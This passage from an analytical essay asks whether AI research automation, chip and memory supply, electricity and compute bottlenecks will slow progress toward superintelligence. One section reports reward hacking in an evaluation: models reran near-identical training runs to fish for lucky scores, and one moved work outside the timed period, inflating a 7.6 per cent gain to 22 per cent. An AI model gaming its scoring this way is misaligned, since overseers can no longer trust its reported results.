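Fable 5 cut the time to 1.83 seconds, a 7.6 per cent improvement that held up over 200 reruns. It began training on pictures shrunk from 32 by 32 pixels to 24 by 24, moved on to 28 by 28, and used the full size only for the last part. The network needed slightly more training because small pictures contain less information, but each early step took much less computation.

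Nobody had used this idea in the public CIFAR contest, though researchers had long used it on ImageNet, a larger image collection. Fable 5 applied a known technique in a new setting, which is the most common and least demanding kind of originality.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both considered the same idea but never tried it. In one run, Opus 4.8 listed it as a candidate, then wrongly recalled that an existing program already worked that way. So the weaker models could come up with the idea but failed to recognise its value, which supports the two interviewees who thought validation was the scarce ability.

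Results from a longer contest were similar. The AI company Prime Intellect had models try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726 after 8.7 days, closing 82 per cent of the gap. The best runs combined techniques similar to published ones, and no model produced a fundamentally new method. People have found deeper improvements in the same family of contests. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the example of Muon, a new way of updating a network's parameters that cut training time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9 in October 2024.

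Inside the companies, people still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although models helped carry them out. Researchers working on the initial training developed some solutions with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.

In June 2026, Anthropic described a larger role for its own models, saying that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts and that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. The two accounts may be compatible, because the few decisions people make could include most of the important ones. Anthropic's statement also doesn't cover paradigm shifts, and if superintelligence does need an idea that nobody has had, that idea would probably be a paradigm shift.

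### Judging which ideas are good

The original authors rejected both papers that the agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1. Both graders said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own, but the agents later went wrong in deciding how seriously to test those hypotheses.

In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent dropped each of its hypotheses after small, weak experiments and then concluded that no approach of that kind would work. One grader called this reasoning "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

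The agents also had AI reviewers, including one that could see only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds of self-review, no reviewer recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never reconsidered their basic approach. The AI reviewers raised many of the graders' main complaints, but listed them alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave both about the same weight.

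Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can recognise bad research, developers could use their verdicts to train AI systems to do better research. But both papers they reviewed were bad, so it is unclear whether the reviewers can recognise good research or would reject everything.

The study was small, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers and might have preferred them. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared. Both models are several months old, and Fable 5 succeeded on CIFAR where Opus 4.8 had failed, which shows how much can change in one generation.

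Judgement is also harder to automate when the systems exaggerate their results. In Epoch's test, both models repeated almost identical training runs so that some would score well by luck. Both wrote in their reasoning that this would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". On CIFAR, the scoring program credited Fable 5's best run with a 22 per cent improvement, which an audit reduced to 7.6 per cent. For example, Fable 5 had moved some work outside the timed period and added a 60-second pause to let the chip cool.

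This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing the task. It reduces the time agents save researchers, because people then have to check every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and their agents readily dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Their agents had no score to maximise, which may explain the difference.

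OpenAI's researchers believe they are still better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One of them doubted that this advantage would last long.

### Harder problems and more researchers

Even a system that could do every part of research would face another difficulty, because discoveries tend to get harder as a field matures. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They found that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

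Their reasoning uses a simple identity:

rate of progress = number of researchers × progress per researcher

The rate stayed at about 35 per cent a year while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so progress per researcher must have fallen to an eighteenth of what it was, a decline of about 7 per cent a year. Bloom and his colleagues also found declines in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole. If AI research follows the same pattern, a constant number of researchers will produce ever slower progress.

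The usual reply is that developers can increase the number of AI researchers much faster than universities can train human ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI instances grows 25-fold a year. At that rate, an 18-fold increase takes about eleven months, while the chip industry took more than 40 years to increase its number of researchers that much.

Moore's law is also a milder case than the figure of 18 suggests. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the period, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. If AI methods became harder to improve at that rate, each doubling in their efficiency would take 14 per cent more researchers than the last but let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress would then accelerate without any new chips, which is known as a software intelligence explosion. It would slow down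 only if each doubling took more than twice as much research as the last. In the American economy as a whole, each doubling of productivity has taken several times as much research as the previous one, so the reply works only if AI research is more like chip-making than like the wider economy.

The number of AI researchers also overstates how much research they can do. Copies of one model tend to come up with similar ideas. In the CIFAR experiment, four of Fable 5's five runs found some form of the same picture-shrinking idea. Each idea also has to be tested, and the tests compete for a limited amount of compute.

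OpenAI's own figures allow a rough test of the reply. In June 2026 its agents still worked fewer hours than its researchers. By early September they did 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), which reports both figures. In the November figures, agents did 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, eleven times the starting level of 0.5.

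The models appear to have improved about 17 per cent faster, not eleven times as fast. On an index of general ability designed by Epoch AI, OpenAI measured a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch estimated 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is loose, because the two organisations measured different periods and much of the extra labour came too late to affect the models on the index. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*).

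OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. That implies six people with agents do about as much as ten without, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, 5.7 agent-workdays on top of each human one would make the team 6.7 times as productive. The answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, but they suggest that most agent labour is worth far less than the same amount of human work.

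If a 1.7-fold speedup applied to the search for a missing idea, it would shorten a ten-year wait to about six years. Better agents would shorten it further, but only up to a point if they improved only at engineering. If engineering took three quarters of a ten-year search, agents that did it instantly would still leave two and a half years of coming up with ideas and judging them.

Pachocki thinks the change could be much more sudden. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year. Then, after one upgrade, the models began to solve long-standing questions in quick succession. He expects a similar "avalanche" of advances in the initial training of models could begin as soon as 2027, because people in deep learning have often overlooked simple ideas for years.

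The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because a program can check a proof with certainty, while a test of a training method uses compute and can succeed by luck, as Epoch's reruns showed. AI systems could find the missing idea quickly if it is simple and shows a benefit in small experiments. But some ideas take years of work before they outperform the methods they replace, and the agents in these studies tended to abandon a promising hypothesis after a few discouraging results.

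## Can the supply of chips and electricity keep growing?

AI agents run on chips, and so do most of the experiments that test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT. A tenfold increase now takes two and a half years instead of fifteen months.

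Epoch's figure measures computing power, so the comparable figure from Genewein and colleagues is 3.75-fold yearly growth, not the 2.5-fold they use for hardware spending. The world's chip supply is therefore growing more slowly than they assume for AI development.

The leading developers can increase their computing power faster than the world supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power still goes to other uses. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

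Growth in supply may still be slowing. Epoch found some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, reaches customers.

### From silicon wafer to running data centre

An AI chip starts as a silicon wafer. A factory, or fab, prints the wafer with the logic circuits that do the arithmetic. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for other firms, has about 90 per cent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced printing machines.

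The logic then goes to advanced packaging, where TSMC mounts it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The memory holds the model's parameters and feeds them to the logic through connections too dense for ordinary packaging. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make HBM in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that the logic is printed about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaged about eight weeks before.

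Finished chips go into servers, which need a building with cooling, transformers and a grid connection. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built its first Colossus data centre in just 122 days.

### The tightest link

Packaging was the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC responded by expanding its packaging capacity from roughly 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 by the end of 2025. The shortage then moved to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the second half of 2025, the four main American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) consumed nearly all the world's HBM. By May 2026 all three HBM suppliers had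 in effect sold out, and Epoch expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, gave a different account in July, saying that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He welcomed a competing packaging technology because customers who could get packaging elsewhere would buy more logic chips from TSMC.

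Profits suggest that memory is scarcer, since sellers can usually charge the most for whatever is hardest to get. Wei said on the same call that he envied a memory company's gross margin of 86 per cent. TSMC's own was 67.7 per cent. Memory was therefore probably the tightest constraint worldwide at the end of 2026, with packaging close behind, though the order could change within months.

The supply of advanced logic chips is likely to tighten next. In 2025, the four designers used more than 90 per cent of the world's HBM and advanced packaging but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic, because phones and computers need it too. AI companies could get more by outbidding phone makers, without waiting for new factories. But an eightfold increase in AI's use of advanced logic would use nearly all of the 2025 supply. If the number of wafers for AI doubled every year, that would take three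 years.

To avoid that, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion and announced another $100 billion for factories in Arizona. According to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a second Arizona factory will start volume production in the third quarter of 2027 and an additional one in Taiwan in the first half of 2028. 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that Wei still could not tell in October whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders.

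Those orders may overstate demand. Wei told analysts that he believed each customer, but that their combined claims were not true. TSMC therefore checks whether its customers' data centres are under construction, so that its chips do not end up in storage.

### Why larger steps take longer

Epoch AI described how these delays could slow the growth of computing power in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The lead time is the wait between deciding on a project and having it running. It depends on how much computing power a developer wants, because larger purchases run into slower parts of the chain. Epoch's estimates date from mid-2025:

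| What has to happen | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Re-equipping a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

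Long lead times slow growth because investors will not pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They pay for one step and wait to see whether it earns money before deciding on the next. The wait gets longer as the steps get larger.

Epoch's best guess was that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, though it thought the figure could be as low as four months. OpenAI had about $15 billion of compute in mid-2025, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch expected lengthening lead times to delay this to 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little under two tenfold increases, so the longer lead time at the end accounts for less than two years of the five-year delay. The rest comes from delays that accumulate over successive rounds of investment.

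Growth has been stronger than this forecast implied. OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year by late 2026. Investors have also been willing to pay before seeing returns, which weakens the forecast's assumption. But no single developer had yet reached the scale at which Epoch's longest lead times apply.

Developers together may have reached the limit of chip supply, because they all buy from the same few factories. Epoch estimates the industry's capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. Wei says that developing TSMC's next generation of chips, building the factories and reaching full production takes five to seven years. Most of the chips that developers can buy in 2028 will therefore come from factories that already exist or are under construction.

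### From a gigawatt to a number of chips

Companies usually describe large data centres by their electrical power. A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor. If a data centre draws a gigawatt at its busiest, three steps give the number of chips it can run:

1. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses take part of the power. Epoch AI estimates that a site draws 1.4 watts for every watt that reaches its computing equipment, which leaves 714 megawatts.
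2. Switches and other equipment outside the servers also need power. The equipment as a whole draws 1.14 times as much as the servers alone, which leaves 627 megawatts for servers.
3. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. The site can therefore run about 61,000 servers, or 490,000 chips.

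Epoch AI estimates that such a site would cost about $30 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt as high as $50 billion, according to The Information.

The number of chips means little unless their quality is also known. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Chinese site at the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips on 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment, which implies the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at Colossus 2. Epoch estimated Colossus 2's power in September at 946 megawatts, so it has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity on less than six times the power.

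China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei is short of chips, and especially of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that goes into them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. The gap exists partly because American export controls stopped Samsung's large sales of HBM to Chinese customers. The shortage holds back Chinese developers but won't necessarily delay superintelligence, because its arrival depends on whichever developer has the most resources or uses them best.

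### Energy and firm power

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, up from about 485 in 2025. AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase. The 2030 total would be roughly 3 per cent of the world's electricity. The IEA attributes the limits on growth to slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory, rather than to a world shortage of energy.

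However, the IEA's figure is lower than recent trends would require. Epoch AI models a typical American data centre with a gigawatt of computing equipment. The equipment runs at 71 per cent of its maximum on average, and cooling and other overheads add 14 per cent, so the site uses about 7 terawatt-hours a year. At that rate, the AI share of the IEA's increase would power about 55 gigawatts of new computing equipment between 2025 and 2030.

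The computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year, while computing per watt improves about 1.4-fold, so the power needed grows about 1.75-fold a year. AI already draws tens of gigawatts. If it draws 30 gigawatts at the end of 2026, this trend would bring it to about 280 gigawatts by the end of 2030, while the IEA's projection would bring it to no more than about 85.

AI would then have less than a third of the computing power the trend predicts, which would put it about sixteen months behind. These figures are rough, and the IEA projected what it expects to happen, not the most that could happen. But the trend cannot continue for long in any case, because two more years of it would require about a fifth of all the electricity the world now generates.

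The near-term difficulty is firm power, meaning electricity that a supplier can guarantee at a particular place at any hour. A country can generate enough energy over a year and still lack the lines and transformers to deliver another gigawatt to one site on a hot afternoon. The IEA found that planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support, and it does not expect developers to build them all. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the largest new data centres in Northern Virginia could wait up to seven years for a connection. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* quotes the investor Reid Hoffman as saying that transformer orders are taking until as late as 2029 to fill.

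Spending more cannot quickly remove these delays, although developers could afford to pay far more for electricity. In Epoch's model data centre, electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $590 million a year, out of a total annual cost of $8.5 billion that includes chips and buildings. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore add only about 7 per cent to the cost of computing.

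Flexible electricity use might help more. Researchers at Duke University led by Tyler Norris estimated in 2025 that American grids could supply another 76 gigawatts to users who agreed to cut back briefly when demand peaked, giving up about 0.25 per cent of their yearly consumption. That would be enough to power all the growth in AI computing that the IEA projects worldwide. But data centre owners dislike leaving expensive chips idle, and many of the sites they want are on the most crowded parts of the grid.

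### Local opposition and moratoria

People who live near planned data centres often object to the noise, the water use and the possible effect on their electricity bills. Some authorities have also restricted new data centres. Singapore paused approvals from 2019 to 2022, and Ireland's grid operator said in 2022 that it did not expect to connect new ones around Dublin before 2028. Several American counties, including some in Georgia and Indiana, imposed temporary bans in 2025.

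ITIF, a think tank that generally favours the technology industry, argues against singling out data centres. It wants regulators to speed up grid connections for everyone, including hospitals and housing, and disputes the claim that data centres inevitably raise household bills.

Local bans tend to move data centres elsewhere. During Singapore's pause, developers built heavily across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor. Moving takes time, however, because a suitable site needs land, permits and a large power connection. A moratorium could delay superintelligence for longer than the move takes if it covered many regions at once, or a whole country with few alternatives. In November 2026, Reuters attributed a fall in technology shares partly to the risk that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

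### Money

Building data centres costs so much that the supply of chips now depends on investors' confidence. American spending on data centres and their equipment rose from 0.7 to 1.4 per cent of economic output during the AI boom. In June 2026, Epoch projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. They would then need to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding.

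Smaller AI companies already rely on borrowed money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, which the company announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion pays for chips and $15.2 billion for data centres. The borrowers are separate companies that own the equipment and buildings. They repay the lenders with rent from Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack.

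Broadcom and Google, two suppliers that profit from the expansion, promise to cover part of the losses if the payments stop. Lenders charged 5.75 per cent on the larger part of the chip debt, which Broadcom supports, and 8.5 per cent on the smaller part, which it does not. The supported lenders are also repaid first, which explains part of the difference.

Epoch concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. This is good evidence about investors' willingness to lend in early 2026, when they arranged much of the debt, but weaker evidence about December, because AI shares fell sharply in the autumn. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November, and the PHLX index of chip companies lost about a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and about whether spending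 on AI would pay off.

A fall in share prices makes raising money more expensive and could make lenders and company boards more cautious, but it does not by itself cancel any orders. If they stopped paying for new projects, the effect would reach the chip supply slowly. Chips that ship in January were already wafers in the autumn. Lenders have committed the money for Anthropic's chips and will release it in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with around $24 billion due by summer 2027. Developers would first cancel or postpone data centres they had not yet begun, most of which would have opened one to two years later.

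TSMC would then buy fewer machines. ASML's machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive and more time to install, so a cut in orders at the end of 2026 would reduce chip output mostly in 2028. Wei has said that the schedule for the additional Arizona factories depends on the market. A market analyst at the trading firm eToro expects chipmakers to feel a slowdown "quickly", according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Their orders and share prices would respond quickly, but their deliveries would respond later.

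The length of the delay depends on how much growth slows and for how long. Suppose the total computing power of the chips sold each year grew 1.5-fold annually for two years instead of 2.5-fold. At the end, the industry would be selling about a third as much computing power as it would have otherwise. If growth then returned to its earlier rate, the industry would remain about thirteen months behind where it would have been.

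There was little sign of such a cut by mid-October, before the worst of the fall in shares. TSMC confirmed its 2026 budget, and analysts expected it to spend roughly a fifth more in 2027, about $75 billion.

### Generating power on site

Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own power supply. xAI installed dozens of portable gas turbines beside its first Colossus site in Memphis, which helps explain why it opened so quickly. Epoch's model assumes that a data centre takes all its power from the grid, and Epoch warns that on-site generation would probably cost more. But even if electricity cost three times as much, the yearly cost of the modelled data centre would rise only from $8.5 billion to about $9.7 billion. Developers would gladly pay the difference to open a year earlier.

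Equipment for generating power on site is also in short supply. By the end of 2025, the American manufacturer GE Vernova had sold almost all the large gas turbines it could make through 2028. Smaller turbines and engines are easier to get, but they burn more fuel for the same electricity and pollute the neighbourhood. Residents and civil rights groups in Memphis objected to them. On-site generation can therefore shorten the delay for particular sites, but it can't remove the industry-wide equipment shortage.

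### Using less power

Chips also get more computing out of the same electricity each year. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months. Computing power grew 3.3-fold a year and electrical power 2.3-fold, so computing per watt improved about 1.4-fold a year.

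Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their basic computing power grew 2.6-fold. This matters most if superintelligence comes from large groups of agents. Epoch also estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, despite the shortage.

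Even if the electricity supply stopped growing, developers could keep increasing their computing power by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. But computing power would then grow only 1.4-fold a year, so a tenfold increase would take about six and a half years instead of two and a half.

### The human brain

General intelligence clearly does not require a power station, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts. By the age of 20, a person's brain has used about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which a gigawatt data centre uses in thirteen seconds. DeepMind's definition of superintelligence compares it with tens of thousands of experts, but 30,000 brains need only 600 kilowatts.

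The comparison shows what is physically possible, but not whether anyone can build it by a particular date, because nobody knows how to reproduce the brain's efficiency. The brain stores information in the same connections that process it, while today's chips spend much of their energy moving data between memory and logic. Copying that design might require new hardware as well as new methods, and the hardware would have to be made in the same slow factories. A developer who tried to get around the electricity shortage this way would therefore need new ideas.

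### How far chips are from physical limits

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat:

minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature. At room temperature, Landauer's minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Colossus 2 uses about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each operation on 8-bit numbers, judging from Epoch's estimates of its power and computing capacity. That is more than a hundred million times the minimum for one bit. Each operation erases many bits, but even if it erased a thousand, it would still use more than 100,000 times the minimum.

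Today's kind of chip cannot get close to that minimum, because its transistors and wires lose energy in other ways. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's best estimate was that this technology could become about 200 times as efficient as the chips of the time. If efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, chips would reach that limit in the late 2030s. The estimate is uncertain, and progress may slow as chips approach the limit. Even if the limit were only 50 times the efficiency of 2023, chips improving at that rate would not reach it before about 2034, whereas shortages of memory, factories and grid connections are already restricting supply.

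## Would progress stop if computing power stopped growing?

If shortages of memory, factories and grid connections stopped developers from increasing their computing power at all, effective compute would still grow for as long as algorithms kept improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year when computing power and algorithms both improve, so a thousandfold increase takes about 2.9 years. With only their estimated threefold yearly gain from algorithms, it would take about 6.3 years, or 3.4 years longer.

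Nobody knows how much more effective compute superintelligence requires. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses data in which each tenfold increase goes with a gain of about 15 points on Epoch AI's index of general ability, so a thousandfold increase would correspond to a gain of about 45 points. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

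The delay is shorter if algorithms improve faster than threefold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which estimates a tenfold yearly improvement across all stages of training.

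| Yearly gain from algorithms | Thousandfold increase if compute grows 3.75-fold a year | Thousandfold increase if compute stops growing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.9 years | 6.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.2 years | 3.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1.9 years | 3.0 years | 1.1 years |

A complete halt is also an extreme case. If chip factories stopped expanding and sold the same amount of computing power each year, the world's stock would keep growing. If sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year, one year of flat sales would enlarge the stock about 1.6-fold, and three years would enlarge it 2.8-fold, ignoring chips that wear out.

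But every figure in the table depends on the assumption that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace without more compute, which is the main point in dispute.

### How much recent progress came from algorithms

Evidence published in December 2026 by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports the assumption. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. That is less than five times the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, from 2023. If training compute had followed the industry's trend of fourfold growth per year, it would have grown 64-fold in those three years.

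The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text, according to a forum discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Another commenter pointed out that it covers only "most" of the year's models, so the largest, such as Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may have used more.

Kaplan also compared each model's score on Anthropic's version of the ability index with its pretraining loss, which measures how badly the base model, the model after its initial training, predicts text. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly equal losses, yet GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. At 15 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, that 22-point gain corresponds to about a thirtyfold increase, without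 a better base model. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model but scored only 137.

Most of these gains came from reinforcement learning, which also takes compute. But Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, concluded that progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms (IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*).

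However, a model's final training run uses only a small part of the compute needed to develop it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training of its models. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Anthropic could have kept its training runs modest while its researchers used many more chips each year to find better methods. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

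### Can researchers replace experiments?

Machine learning researchers seldom know whether a method works until they have trained a model with it, and training requires chips. If a company replaced its researchers with a million AI systems, most of those systems might have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that substitute for each other imperfectly. Applied to AI research, it reads:

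output = (a × K^p + (1 − a) × L^p)^(1/p)

Output is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is compute and L is research labour, whether human or artificial. The weight a sets the relative importance of compute, and p sets how easily one input can replace the other. Let K, L and output all equal 1 today. If p is negative, L^p shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and only the compute term remains. Output then approaches a ceiling of a^(1/p), however many researchers the company adds. With a at 0.5, the pace of progress would rise as follows:

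| p | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 2.4 times | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 3.0 times | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No ceiling |

The sceptics' case depends on p being well below zero. Epoch AI researchers took a value of −0.4 from a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing. Economists' estimates for the wider economy range from −1.2, which gives a ceiling of about 2, to −0.15, which gives a ceiling of about 100.

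In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, and got opposite answers from two versions of the formula. When they counted all research compute, labour appeared to replace compute easily. When they counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company could run, the two were strong complements, meaning that neither was much use without the other. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

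Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues against a low ceiling in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Its first argument is that figures from manufacturing are a poor guide to a future with vastly more research labour. Economists usually observe ratios of labour to capital that vary about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour thousands of times. The table supports this, since values of p from −0.4 to 0 give similar results at ten times the labour and very different ones at a thousand times.

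Economic studies also count workers without accounting for how smart they are. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Their median answer was six times, which exceeds the ceiling of 5.7 for p = −0.4, though it rests on only eight guesses.

Better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. When the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves, they can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Sceptics reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms do not increase the number of those. Forethought points out that developers' largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the world's chips could run fewer and fewer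 near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This counts against the idea that the number of near-frontier experiments strictly limits progress. But the compute available for smaller experiments grew rapidly over the same period, and a freeze would stop that growth too.

Forethought concluded that p probably lies between −0.2 and 0, close enough to zero that a shortage of compute would hold back AI research only after it had already sped up a great deal. It gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware. Forethought presented these estimates in a rough note for discussion.

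### Diminishing returns

Even if AI researchers did not need extra experiments, the difficulty of making discoveries might grow faster than the number of researchers. A parameter called r measures this as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

If AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would accelerate only if r were above 1, meaning that each doubling of efficiency took less than twice as much research as the last. If r were exactly 1, progress would continue at a steady rate, and if it were below 1, each doubling would take longer than the one before.

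Small differences in r have large effects. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If r is 1, ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain, take five years. If r is 2, each doubling takes 29 per cent less time than the last, and ten take about 20 months. If r is 0.8, each takes 19 per cent longer than the last, and ten take about 12 years.

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both grow threefold a year, which puts r at the threshold of 1. If inputs grow threefold a year but efficiency grows sixfold, r is about 1.6. Tenfold growth in efficiency gives 2.1, and 1.5-fold growth, one estimate for small models, gives less than 0.4. The growth of research inputs is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running its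 own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower than these figures suggest.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

The estimates for small and large models differ because some methods become more useful as training runs grow. Examples include the transformer and the mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word.

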